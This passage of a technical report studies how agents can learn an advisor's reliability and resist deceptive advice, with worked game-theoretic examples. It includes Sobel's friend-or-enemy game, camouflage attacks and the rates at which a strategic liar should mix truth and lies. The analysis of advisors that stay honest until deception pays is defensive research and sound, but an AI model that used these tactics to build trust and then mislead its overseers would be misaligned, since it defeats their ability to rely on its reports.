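The two properties can now be defined exactly. Let $L(m, g)$ be the expected reward that an agent using method $m$ loses, compared with ignoring all advice, when its advisor behaves according to $g$. If the advice helps, $L$ is negative. Robustness concerns the average loss over a fixed distribution $D$ of errors:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\,[\,L(m, g)\,]$$

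Resilience concerns the largest loss over all the strategies $G$ that the advisor could use:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(m) = \max_{g \in G} L(m, g)$$

The distribution $D$ stays the same whatever method the agent uses, but taking the maximum means the advisor can choose its strategy after seeing the method. Prorok and colleagues draw a matching distinction for robot teams, where a "targeted" disturbance has a goal behind it and can adapt when the robots change. They add that the best-designed complex networks withstand random failures of their parts but are remarkably fragile to deliberate attacks.

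Let $G$ be the set of strategies that the advisor's powers allow. If $G$ includes every kind of error in $D$, the average loss cannot exceed the worst loss, so a low worst loss guarantees a low average, but not the reverse. In the ten-decision example, the average loss was 5.9 points, while the worst was 50 for an advisor limited to one lie. Because the worst loss depends on $G$, it would rise to 59 if the advisor could lie every time.

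An agent that ignores all advice has a worst loss of zero, so the worst loss alone is a poor goal. We also need to measure how well the agent does when the advice is good. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) uses such a pair of measures for algorithms that must act without knowing future inputs. It compares each algorithm's cost with the lowest possible cost, once with correct advice and once with advice chosen by a malicious party.

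In the simplest case, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $B$, without knowing how long the season will last. If an advisor says "buy now" or "always rent" and is right, following the advice gives the lowest possible cost. If "always rent" is a lie, the skier who follows it keeps paying until the season ends, and the total can be any number of times the lowest possible cost. Without advice, a skier can guarantee paying no more than twice the lowest possible cost.

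The paper gives a family of rules between these extremes. The advice states whether the season will be shorter than $B$ days. If it says yes, the skier rents but buys on day $B$ if the season is still going. Otherwise the skier buys on day $k$, a number fixed beforehand. The two ratios are

$$1 + \frac{k-1}{B} \quad\text{(correct advice)}, \qquad 1 + \frac{B-1}{k} \quad\text{(malicious advice)}$$

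With skis that cost 10, buying on day 1 gives ratios of 1 and 10, buying on day 5 gives 1.4 and 2.8, and buying on day 10 gives 1.9 for both. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that no rule without randomness can improve one of these ratios without worsening the other, however detailed the advice. In this problem, protecting against bad advice therefore requires giving up some of the benefit of good advice.

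### How fields use the two words

Other sources often reverse these terms. Research on online algorithms, the field of the skier problem, uses "robustness" for the worst case. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a robust algorithm as one whose cost stays within a stated multiple of the optimum for every input and every prediction, however inaccurate. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) defines robustness in terms of a malicious adversary who generates the advice. *Smoothed Online Optimization for Target Tracking* (2025) uses both words, describing robustness as "resilience against arbitrary prediction errors".

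These papers use "smoothness" to mean a guarantee that weakens gradually as the prediction error grows. The 2022 noise test measured something similar by simulation. Zhao and colleagues warn that smoothness does not imply robustness, because a guarantee that keeps weakening with the error may place no limit on the loss. Conversely, an algorithm with an unbeatable pair of ratios for perfect and arbitrary predictions can still perform badly when the prediction is only slightly wrong, so testing with deceptive advice would not replace testing with noisy advice.

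Some models fall between random error and a full worst case. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) object to models in which bad predictions are random, because these cannot represent structured errors such as mislabelling. In their own model, the advice is a proposed answer for the algorithm's next decision, so it is much like a recommended action. A helpful guide normally chooses the advice, but with probability $\beta$ an adversary who knows the entire input chooses it instead. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives what they call robustness.

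At intermediate values, the adversary controls what the lies contain, but their timing is random. At the junction, an advisor that lied on a randomly chosen half of its turns would have an average effect of zero, the same as a purely random advisor. An advisor that could choose when to lie might do much more harm.

Papers on teams of learning agents also tend to use "robustness" for protection from deliberate deception. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Obraztsova and An (2021) train a model to generate the most damaging messages it can, and treat the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. They aim to improve the defender's worst-case performance, which is resilience in the sense used here.

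"Resilience" has moved in the other direction in some recent work on language models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, study groups of language-model agents that discuss a question over several rounds. In each round, every agent has a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at that error rate, their measure of resilience is

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\, dp$$

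This measure averages accuracy over random failures and divides it by the accuracy without failures, so it corresponds to what this report calls robustness. Zhou and colleagues chose to study random failures because, they argue, earlier work had concentrated on attacks and largely overlooked non-malicious errors.

Engineers often use "resilience" to mean recovery or adaptation. An agent that was designed with deceptive advisors in mind, and that withstands them without changing how it works, would be closer to "robust" than "resilient" under Prorok and colleagues' definitions.

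*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) includes recovery in its resilience score. In its experiments, groups of people and groups of language-model agents harvested apples from shared trees alongside a bot that took too many, and apples were removed at random during play. The score compares each group's welfare with an undisturbed baseline, both while conditions are getting worse and while they are improving. By such a measure, the agent with the skip rule might look fairly resilient, because it needs only two correct readings to recover once the advisor stops lying, but its worst loss would still include every wrong move it made before then.

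## Learning how reliable an advisor is, and when to reverse its advice

The agent at the junction never detected the advisor's lies because its designer had fixed its trust setting before any message arrived. In 2025, Asmar and Kochenderfer let the agent learn that setting. They made the advisor's λ part of the hidden state, so the agent infers it from the same evidence it uses to infer other hidden variables, such as the opponent's position.

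### Treating the advisor's λ as unknown

The method gives the advisor one of five types: λ = 0 (random advice), 1, 2, 5 or 10. The agent keeps a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every pair of a state and a type. After it takes action $a$, observes $o$ and hears recommendation $\sigma$, its new probability for a pair is

$$b'(s',\lambda') \propto P(\sigma \mid s',\lambda')\; P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s,\lambda} P(s',\lambda' \mid s,\lambda,a)\, b(s,\lambda)$$

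This is the 2022 update with the advisor's type added to each state. A recommendation that fits the agent's current beliefs raises the probability of the high types. A recommendation that conflicts with them can change the agent's belief about the state or lower its estimate of the advisor's reliability, and usually does some of both.

To allow for changes in the advisor's quality, the method includes a probability $t_p$ that the advisor switches type at each step, with the other four types equally likely:

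$$P(\lambda' \mid \lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 - t_p & \text{if } \lambda' = \lambda \\[4pt] t_p/4 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested a static learner, with $t_p = 0$, and an adaptive learner, with $t_p = 0.05$. When the adaptive learner receives no advice, it gradually loses what it has learned about the advisor. After about 33 steps without advice, roughly the length of a game of Tag, it treats all five advisor types as almost equally likely. This forgetting helps it detect when a good advisor has become a bad one, but it also discards the evidence against a bad advisor during a period of silence.

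The 2025 agent can also use a turn to ask for a recommendation. In RockSample nothing else changes during that turn, and the tests deducted 1 point per request, the same as for a sensor reading. In Tag the agent stands still while the opponent keeps moving. To decide whether a request is worthwhile, the agent has to predict the possible answers, which depend on the action values. The designer therefore solves the task once without the ask action and uses the resulting values to model the advisor. The designer can also cap the number of requests to avoid constantly questioning human advisors.

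### How well the learners did

When advice arrived at every step, the static learner did almost as well as an agent that had the correct λ from the start. In tests on Tag and both versions of RockSample, with advisors at λ = 1, 2 and 5, the two scored within 0.1 points of each other in all nine combinations. That includes the eight-rock problem with the λ = 1 advisor, where too much trust had left the agent worse off than with no advice. The learner's task was made easier because its list of types always included the true λ.

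The table shows results from Tag when the agents had to ask for advice and could ask any number of times. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the number of requests per game.

| Agent | Random advisor (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| Fixed at λ = 5 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.7 (9.2) | −7.3 (3.5) |
| Static learner | −11.3 (0.3) | −11.0 (5.3) | −7.4 (3.2) |
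| Adaptive learner | −12.6 (5.8) | −11.1 (6.4) | −7.4 (3.0) |

With a random advisor, the static learner soon stopped asking for advice. It averaged 0.33 requests per game over runs of 15 games and scored only half a point less than with no advisor. The adaptive learner kept asking to check whether the advisor had improved, so it lost more points.

In the four-rock problem, where an agent loses a point for each request, neither learner ever asked for advice, whatever the advisor's quality. This protected them from random advisors, which lowered the score of the agent with λ fixed at 5 from 10.2 to 3.2. But it also kept them from finding out when an advisor was good, so they missed the 1.6 points that the fixed agent gained from an excellent one.

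Asmar and Kochenderfer also changed the advisor's quality partway through a series of Tag games. With advice at every step, the adaptive learner recovered soon after the quality dropped, while the static learner did badly for longer because its estimate of the advisor's quality had become slow to change. When the agents could ask for advice only once per game, both learners did worse than the unaided agent after the drop, though the adaptive one again adjusted faster.

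### What a learner makes of a liar

No type has λ below zero, so the learner can mistake a consistent liar for a reliable advisor and take a false state to be true.

We can see this at the junction, in the version with three actions worth 5, 4 and 3. The opponent stays to the north, the agent is 90% sure of this, and the advisor keeps saying "west". The agent starts with the probabilities from the 2025 paper's tests with changing advisors, which are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the five types in order. The static learner's update then gives the following.

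| Lies so far | Belief in north (the truth) | Chance that the advisor is random | Average λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 39% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.6 |

The first lie somewhat lowers the agent's trust in the advisor. But it also shifts the agent's belief towards west, so later lies agree with that belief, and after five of them the agent trusts the advisor more than it did at the start.

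Learning how reliable the advisor is offers some protection. A random advisor would say "west" a third of the time in any state, so in the long run each lie can favour "west, with an excellent advisor" over "north, with a random advisor" by only about three to one. An agent with λ fixed at 5 would treat the same lie as favouring west by 22,000 to one. Suppose the learner also gets one sensor reading per lie. If the sensor is 90% accurate, each reading multiplies the odds on north by 5.8 on average (geometric mean). This outweighs the lie, so the learner will eventually decide that the advisor is random and ignore it. If the sensor is 80% accurate, the average is only 2.3, and the learner will end up believing the lies.

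So an agent with good enough senses can stop being misled by an advisor that consistently lies, although it will misdiagnose the problem. Because it cannot conclude that the advisor is lying, it cannot make use of the lies by reversing them.

Philosophers who study testimony face the same choice. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of how a listener judges a claim and its source together. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, so the listener can never identify a systematic liar. In Olsson's model, the listener considers every level of reliability, from always right to always wrong.

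### Adding the possibility that the advisor lies

The simplest repair is to add an advisor type that is always wrong. Suppose the world is in state L or state R, and an agent is 90% sure of L. The agent believes there is an 80% chance that its advisor is always right and a 20% chance that it is always wrong. It then hears advice that fits R.

Only two explanations survive. Either the state is R and the advisor is honest, which had probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or the state is L and the advisor is lying, which had probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The agent's new probability for L is

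$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.08} \approx 0.69$$

The agent is also 69% sure that the advisor lies, because after this advice L is true exactly when the advisor is lying. If the agent had assumed that a bad advisor answers at random instead of lying, the same advice would have left it 50% sure of L.

Repeating the lie no longer helps the advisor. Both surviving explanations predict a second "R", so hearing it changes nothing, whereas the coin-tossing version would drop from 50% to 35%. The agent's own observations now also count as evidence against the advisor. One correct reading from an 80% accurate sensor raises the probability of L to 90%, and with it the probability that the advisor lies. When the agent next faces an even choice, it can do the opposite of what the advisor says and expect to be right 90% of the time.

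This agent can still be fooled, as other starting numbers show. In each row the truth is L and the advisor falsely indicates R.

| Sure of L before | Trust in the advisor before | Sure of L after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 32% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% |
| 60% | 80% | 27% |
| 40% | 80% | 14% |

The lie works whenever the agent trusts the advisor more than its own view of the state. In the last row, the agent already leaned mistakenly towards R, and the lie agrees with it, so its trust in the advisor rises from 80% to 86%. An advisor might also earn trust deliberately by giving good advice before it starts lying.

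This protection can also make the agent distrust honest advisors. If the truth is R and an honest advisor says so, the agent makes the same calculation and ends up 69% sure that the advisor is a liar. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that, in Olsson's model, the listener's prior opinion can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim, and a critic might call this confirmation bias. They also point out that leaving liars out of the model may make beliefs more accurate if real liars are rare, though this argument is weaker for an agent that expects attacks.

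Adding negative values of λ to the 2025 list would not be enough to model liars. At λ = −1 the formula makes an advisor more likely to recommend bad actions, so in the three-action junction "west" would become evidence for north. But in Tag, the penalty for a mistaken tag is much larger than for a step in the wrong direction, so an advisor with λ = −1 would be thousands of times more likely to recommend the tag than the step. A liar who says "west" because it sounds plausible would not fit this type, and the agent would keep treating the lies as honest advice. A better model would have the liar recommend what an honest advisor would recommend in some other state.

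### When reversal works

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) found that people can learn to reverse a source's advice. They asked 123 American adults to judge which of two policies was better on an imaginary planet, after seeing which policy each of five experts endorsed. The experts at one "news station" were right 75% of the time, those at another 50%, and those at a third 25%. A fourth station favoured one of the policies. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 28 rounds per station, then answered six test questions without feedback. On average, they followed the first station, largely ignored the second, and reversed the third. They tended to assume at first that a station was helpful. When the feedback was noisy, they still learned, but struggled to spot a station's bias.

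Machines can do the same if they have some independent evidence of what is right. In an experiment by Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, an agent learned a small version of Pac-Man while simulated trainers told it whether its moves were right or wrong. If a trainer's feedback is correct with probability $C$, then hearing "right" should multiply the odds that the move was the best one by

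$$\frac{C}{1-C}$$

This ratio is 4 for a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, 1 for one who guesses at random, and 1/4 for one who is correct only 20% of the time. The agent estimated $C$ by comparing the feedback with what it had learned from the game's own rewards. Trainers who were correct 20% and 80% of the time were about equally useful, and trainers helped less the closer they were to 50%. When Yamagata and colleagues fixed $C$ at 0.8 for every trainer, those whose actual accuracy was different did severe damage.

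This symmetry holds only when there are two possible answers. If a liar must choose among four directions and says "west", the agent learns only that the answer is one of the other three. That is about 0.4 bits of information, compared with 2 bits from an honest advisor.

### Learning negative trust without a score

The Pac-Man agent could use the game's score to work out which trainers had things backwards. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, take on a harder problem, in which the agent has no score and must learn from experts what to aim for. Each expert sees pairs of the agent's attempts and says which is better. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of attempt $\tau$, the probability that expert $k$ prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$ is

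$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha_k\,[R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)]\big)}$$

The method learns the reward function and each expert's trust value $\alpha_k$ together. A positive value means the expert tends to prefer the better attempt. At zero, the expert's answers carry no information about the reward. At a negative value, the expert tends to prefer the worse attempt, so the method in effect reverses that expert's answers.

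Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities the same. The agent therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether it has three honest experts and one liar or three liars and one honest expert, and choosing wrongly would make it pursue the opposite of the intended goal. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in every expert and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The first learning step then goes in the direction that most experts favour, and later steps raise the trust values of the experts who agree with that direction.

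They tested this on artificial data with a known reward, running each mixture of experts 200 times. With three reliable experts and one who always favoured the worse attempt, the method found the right direction in every run, but this fell to 36% of runs when the reward function started from large random values. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it found the wrong direction in every run. They also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts, each of whom was reliable, random or adversarial. The method was right about 99% of the time when the reliable experts outnumbered the adversarial ones, and close to chance when the two groups were equal in size.

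Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots using answers from four experts, one of them adversarial. On a manipulation task called Sweep-Into, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, an existing method that trusts every expert equally, stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out individual answers that look wrong, reached about half their method's success rate. Reversing an adversary's answers provides information that filtering discards. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the agent scored 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and an adversary. Replacing the adversary with a third random expert lowered the score to 263. The adversary was more useful than the random expert in three of the four such comparisons available.

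These adversaries always favoured the worse attempt, so their advice could be reversed. Hosseini and colleagues also tested an expert that reversed only some of its answers, chosen at random. The expert's trust value settled near zero when it reversed half of its answers, and ended up slightly positive when it reversed a quarter.

The reason is that the method has a single trust value for each expert. If an expert reverses a share $f$ of its answers, its average push towards the truth is proportional to $1 - 2f$, because each lie cancels an honest answer. At $f = 1/2$ the average push is zero, and reversing everything the expert says would correct half of its answers and spoil the other half. At $f = 1/4$ the expert is still helpful on balance.

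Reducing the weight makes sense if the lies are random. But the malicious advisor in the ten-decision example, which lied only on the most consequential decision, would still get a clearly positive trust value. An agent might do better with a separate trust value for each kind of situation, which Hosseini and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why a clever liar sometimes tells the truth

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, use a card game to explain the advantage of mixing truth and lies. The game has three cards, an ace, a king and a queen, and the highest wins. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies and says "queen", Alice knows that he has the ace. He must sometimes tell the truth to keep her uncertain.

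For yes-or-no questions, we can work out exactly how often. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and the advisor is honest with probability $p$ and otherwise strategic. If a strategic advisor tells the truth at rate $a$, the answers the agent hears are true with probability $p + (1-p)a$. They carry no information at all when this equals one half, which gives

$$a = \frac{1 - 2p}{2 - 2p}$$

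*Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) derives how often a strategic advisor should tell the truth to hide it best from a listener who cannot check past answers. If a fraction $p = 0.2$ of advisors are honest, a strategic advisor should tell the truth 37.5% of the time, so that the listener hears the truth half the time overall. If strategic advisors always lied, the listener would hear the truth only 20% of the time and could be right 80% of the time by reversing every answer. Once most advisors are honest, strategic advisors cannot bring the overall rate down to one half, and they hide the truth best by always lying.

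Dishonest advisors have a harder time hiding the truth when there are more possible answers. The 2015 paper shows that, with $N$ equally likely answers, strategic advisors can make advice worthless only if the honest share is at most $1/N$. Suppose there are four possible answers and 40% of advisors are honest. The others hide the truth best by picking evenly among the three false answers. The agent then hears the true answer 40% of the time and each false one 20% of the time, so the advice is still useful even though most advisors are lying.

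A similar threshold appears when we measure the agent's reward instead of information. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an agent that knows the probability that its advisor is honest and wants the highest reward it can guarantee, whatever a dishonest advisor does. With two possible states, the agent should ignore the advice if that probability is below 1/2. With n states, the threshold can be as low as 1/n.

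In a two-state problem, reversing an advisor's advice guarantees nothing if the advisor can adapt. An agent that knows its advisor is probably dishonest could reverse everything it hears, but a dishonest advisor that expected this would tell the truth, and the agent would be wrong every time. Reversal suits sources that cannot adapt, such as a miswired sensor or a liar who does not know that the agent has caught on.

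Above the threshold, Dworczak and Smolin's best rule has the agent accept moderate claims as they stand and replace an extreme claim with the most extreme one it is still willing to believe. Suppose L and R start out equally likely, and an advisor who knows the truth is honest with probability 0.8. If the agent's best action varies smoothly with its belief, it should treat "certainly R" as if it meant "80% likely to be R". The agent must know the advisor's probability of being honest to apply this rule. If it estimates that probability from past advice, a dishonest advisor has a reason to give honest advice for a while.

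## Advisors that are honest until deception pays

A record of good advice is evidence that an advisor means well only if a malicious advisor would have produced a worse one. Suppose an advisor is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the agent to fail. After a run of true reports, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the advisor is a friend by

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{an enemy would have made the same true reports})}$$

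If a malicious advisor would have lied at random half the time, ten true reports multiply the odds that the advisor is honest by 1,024. But a malicious advisor might tell the truth ten times in order to be believed on the eleventh. The factor is then 1, because both kinds of advisor would have given the same ten reports, and the agent has learned nothing about which kind it has.

In a tactic called camouflage, an advisor behaves honestly until it has built up trust, then starts to deceive. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes this tactic in ratings of online sellers and warns that models which assume stable behaviour may be vulnerable to it. The 2025 method for learning an advisor's type has this weakness. Its adaptive version allows the advisor's quality to change, but at random times, whereas a malicious advisor would choose the most damaging time.

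### The friend-or-enemy game

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That person builds a reputation by behaving reliably, and the theory describes when they benefit from exploiting it.

In a simple version of the game, the advisor is a friend with probability $p$ and otherwise an enemy, and only the advisor knows which. The advisor and the agent face a series of decisions, and both know in advance how important each one is. For each decision, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor sees the state and tells the agent it is 0 or 1, either truthfully or not. The agent then chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the agent learns the true state and therefore whether the advisor lied.

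The advisor's messages are cheap talk, meaning that they carry no direct reward or penalty. An agent that knew its advisor was an adversary would ignore them, but here the advisor might be cooperative.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, ran a version of this game with human players. For a decision of importance $x$ and true state $s$, their payoffs are

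$$\text{agent: } x\,[1-(a-s)^2], \qquad \text{enemy: } x\,(a-s)^2$$

With these payoffs, the agent does best by setting $a$ equal to the probability it assigns to state 1. If it thinks the message is false with probability $d$, it chooses a number at distance $d$ from the message. The enemy then gets $x(1-d)^2$ from a lie and $xd^2$ from the truth. When $d$ is one half, both equal $x/4$, which is also what the agent loses if it has no advice.

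Because a friend never lies, one lie proves that the advisor is an enemy. From then on the agent ignores the messages, and the enemy earns $x/4$ per decision. The enemy therefore has to choose when to tell its first lie.

### Two decisions, worth 1 and 10

Suppose there are only two decisions, a small one worth 1 and then a big one worth 10. Let $t$ be the probability that an enemy tells the truth on the small decision. An agent that knows this should doubt the small message with probability $d = (1-p)(1-t)$. If the message turns out to be true, the agent's new probability that the advisor is a friend is

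$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,t}$$

On the big decision the enemy has no reputation left to protect. If $q$ is above one half, it lies for certain, and the agent, who leans towards the message with weight $q$, gives it $10q^2$. We can now compare the enemy's two plans. Telling the truth and then lying earns $d^2 + 10q^2$. Lying at once earns $(1-d)^2$, plus 10/4 on the big decision once the agent has stopped listening. Waiting is at least as good when

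$$10\left(q^2 - \tfrac14\right) \ge 1 - 2d$$

The left side is what the enemy gains by still being believed on the big decision, and the right side is what it gives up by telling the truth on the small one. If every enemy waits, then $t = 1$, $q = p$ and $d = 0$, and the condition becomes $p^2 \ge 0.35$. So when the chance that the advisor is a friend is above about 59%, an enemy always tells the truth on the small decision and lies on the big one.

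When friends are less common, it cannot be an equilibrium for all enemies to wait, because the agent would trust the big message too little to make waiting worthwhile. Some enemies must therefore lie early, just enough to make lying early and waiting equally good for an enemy. If friends make up a quarter of advisors or less, enemies can mix truth and lies so that both messages are worthless to the agent.

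| Chance of a friend at the start | Enemy tells the truth on the small decision | Chance of a friend after a true message | Chance that the big message is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The advisor's record is most informative when enemies are common, because some of them reveal themselves by lying early. When enemies are rare, a true message on the small decision gives the agent no information about whether the advisor is a friend, so its trust in the advisor should not change. The agent should still use the advice on the big decision. If the chance of a friend is 80%, leaning 80% towards the message lowers the expected loss to 1.6, compared with 2.5 for an agent that ignores it.

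This result requires the later decision to be sufficiently more important than the earlier one. An agent with no advice already loses $x/4$ on a later decision of importance $x$, so the enemy gains at most $3x/4$ from being fully believed on it. By telling the truth on the earlier decision, the enemy forgoes a gain of up to 1. If the later decision is less than 4/3 as important as the earlier one, an enemy that the agent trusts almost completely will lie on the earlier decision.

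### How people play it

In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, agents made twenty decisions, and the fifth counted five times as much as each of the others. One advisor in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the agent did badly. In the main version, these people had to lie roughly half the time but could choose when, and the agents knew the overall rate.

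About 27% of the human advisors told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth decision, compared with about 14% in equilibrium. This tactic also earned more than the others, whereas in equilibrium every plan that enemies use earns the same. It worked because the agents trusted advisors with clean records too much on the fifth decision.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with a simple mistake. An agent that hears "human advisors lie half the time" may treat each one as tossing a coin before every message. Four true reports then raise the probability of a machine from 20% to

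$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/2)^4} = 0.8$$

and the agent expects a lie on the fifth decision only 10% of the time. In fact, the humans who planned to lie at that point slightly outnumbered the machines. A model in which three quarters of the players reason in this coarse way fitted most versions of the experiment.

Some results fit less well. When the game ended right after the important decision, only 5% of advisors used the tactic, although the later decisions should make no difference to the equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that agents may seem less naive to the advisor when the important decision comes last, but they do not fully explain the result. Telling the agents what the human advisors wanted made little difference in the first two games, though players learned something after that.

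### Hiding lies among honest errors

In the game so far, one lie ends the enemy's influence, because friends never make false reports. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisors whose private information is unreliable, such as a market insider whose announcements affect prices. Because even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, the public cannot easily tell whether a false announcement was a lie, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

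Errors in advisors' information make an enemy's occasional lies harder to detect. Suppose every advisor's information is right 90% of the time, a friend reports it faithfully, and an enemy reverses a quarter of its reports. The friend's reports are then false 10% of the time and the enemy's 30%. A false report therefore multiplies the odds that an advisor is a friend by 1/3, whereas it would reduce them to zero if the information were always right. An agent that was 80% sure an advisor was a friend becomes 57% sure after one false report, and five true reports bring it back to 82%.

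An enemy that kept lying at this rate would eventually lose the agent's trust. It can do better by lying when its reputation is high and telling the truth when it is low. The agent can't simply drop an advisor after one error, since a friend with this accuracy has a 65% chance of making at least one false report in ten.

### When a well-meaning advisor distorts its advice

Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let the friend choose whether to lie, and found that it may do so to avoid looking like an enemy.

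In one of Morris's examples, a financial advisor knows something about a risky investment. A good advisor wants what the investor wants, while a bad one has surplus stock to sell and wants the investor to buy whether or not the investment is sound. The bad advisor is biased rather than malicious, since it doesn't mind if the investor profits. The investor acts on the advice, sees how the investment turned out, and consults the same advisor about another one.

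Suppose that the investor thinks the advisor is good with probability 80%, that a good advisor's information is right 90% of the time, and that good advisors are honest while bad ones always say "buy". Suppose the advisor says "buy" and the investment does well. A good advisor would have said this 90% of the time and a bad one always, so the investor's trust falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.78$$

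The advisor's reputation went down even though its advice was right. If it had said "don't buy", its reputation would have risen to 100%, even if that advice had been wrong.

Morris proved that in every first-round equilibrium where the advice carries information, sending the message that a biased advisor favours lowers the sender's reputation. A good advisor who wants the investor to listen next time therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" even when buying is right. If future influence matters enough to the advisor, the first round of advice carries no information. This can happen even if the advisor cares about its reputation only because it has useful advice to give later.

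Keeping a record can therefore make a bad advisor behave better for a while and help the agent tell whether its advisor is good or bad, but it can also silence a good one. Morris showed that any of these effects can be the largest, so an agent may sometimes gain by promising in advance not to hold advice against the advisor. That promise would hurt an agent facing Sobel's enemy, who could then lie without losing the agent's trust.

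### Growing stakes and the threat to stop listening

An obvious precaution is to start with unimportant decisions. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives this some support, although in its model the advisor's preferences are common knowledge and it is the agent who may be secretly biased towards actions the advisor dislikes. One of the two chooses how to divide the total importance of the relationship between periods.

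If the possible bias is large and the agent's initial reputation is bad enough, the decisions become more important over time in the equilibrium that is best for both sides. A biased agent behaves well early on because it wants truthful advice on the bigger decisions to come. When the possible bias is larger, the decisions start smaller and grow faster.

This argument relies on a shared interest in truthful communication, which the friend-or-enemy game lacks. In Atakan and colleagues' model, both the biased agent and the advisor gain from truthful communication, so the prospect of more of it can keep a biased party cooperating until near the end. An enemy gains from honest communication only by exploiting it, so a schedule that moves from small decisions to big ones encourages the enemy to wait for the big ones before deceiving.

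The agent might also threaten never to believe a liar again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) examine this threat in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, where an advisor and an agent with a known conflict of interest meet repeatedly, with a new decision each time. The threat can support completely truthful advice in an ordinary equilibrium. But once the advisor has lied, carrying out the threat deprives both of useful communication, so both would prefer to resume it.

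Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria that the two would not want to renegotiate in this way. None of these equilibria gives the agent close to its best possible payoff. The efficient ones involve a compromise, such as the advisor telling the truth and the agent sometimes acting in the advisor's interest instead of its own.

The problem disappears if the advisor is a known enemy whose gains are exactly the agent's losses. No bargain could then make both better off, so ignoring the advisor is a credible response. A designer could also build the rule into a machine so that it cannot renegotiate, but with noisy information the machine would permanently lose some honest advisors.

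### Is camouflage the worst attack?

Wang and colleagues compared camouflage with every other way of mixing truth and lies over time, in the same 2016 paper that contains the result about how often a strategic advisor should tell the truth. They describe an attack as a random process in which the attacker's probability of telling the truth next depends on the history of truths and lies so far. Under camouflage this probability is 1 for the first $k$ ratings and 0 afterwards. For an attacker who always lies, it is always 0.

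They measure an attack's harm by how many bits of information a user can get from the ratings about what the advisors really observed. Each rating is a yes or no, so $n$ honest ratings would carry $n$ bits, and a more harmful attack leaves fewer. They assume the user knows the attacker's strategy and the share of honest advisors, and they give every rating the same weight.

The results depend on what the user can learn about past ratings:

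- A "blind" user never finds out whether a rating was true, so there is no point in building a reputation first. Attackers do best to use the truth-telling rate from the earlier result for every rating.
- An "aware" user always finds out. Attackers can make $n$ ratings worthless to this user only if the honest share is at most $1/2^n$, which is about 3% for five ratings.
- A "general" user finds out with some accuracy between these extremes. For two ratings, attackers can make them worthless only if at most a quarter of the advisors are honest, and this limit is the same however slight the user's hindsight is. Numerical results for five ratings show the same pattern, with a limit of 1/32.

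Camouflage harms an aware user exactly as much as constant lying, no matter when the attacker switches, provided it lies at some point. This is because the first lie exposes the attacker, and the user can reverse every answer after that. With five ratings and 80% honest advisors, the user gets 4.28 of the 5 bits under either attack, according to the formulas of Wang and colleagues.

The most harmful attack leaves only 3.29 bits. The attacker in effect chooses at random among all the sequences of truths and lies that contain at least one lie. It tells the truth on the first rating with probability 15/31, and this probability falls with each truth until an attacker that has told four must lie on the fifth rating. After its first lie, it lies or tells the truth with equal probability each time, so the user can no longer recover the truth by reversing its answers.

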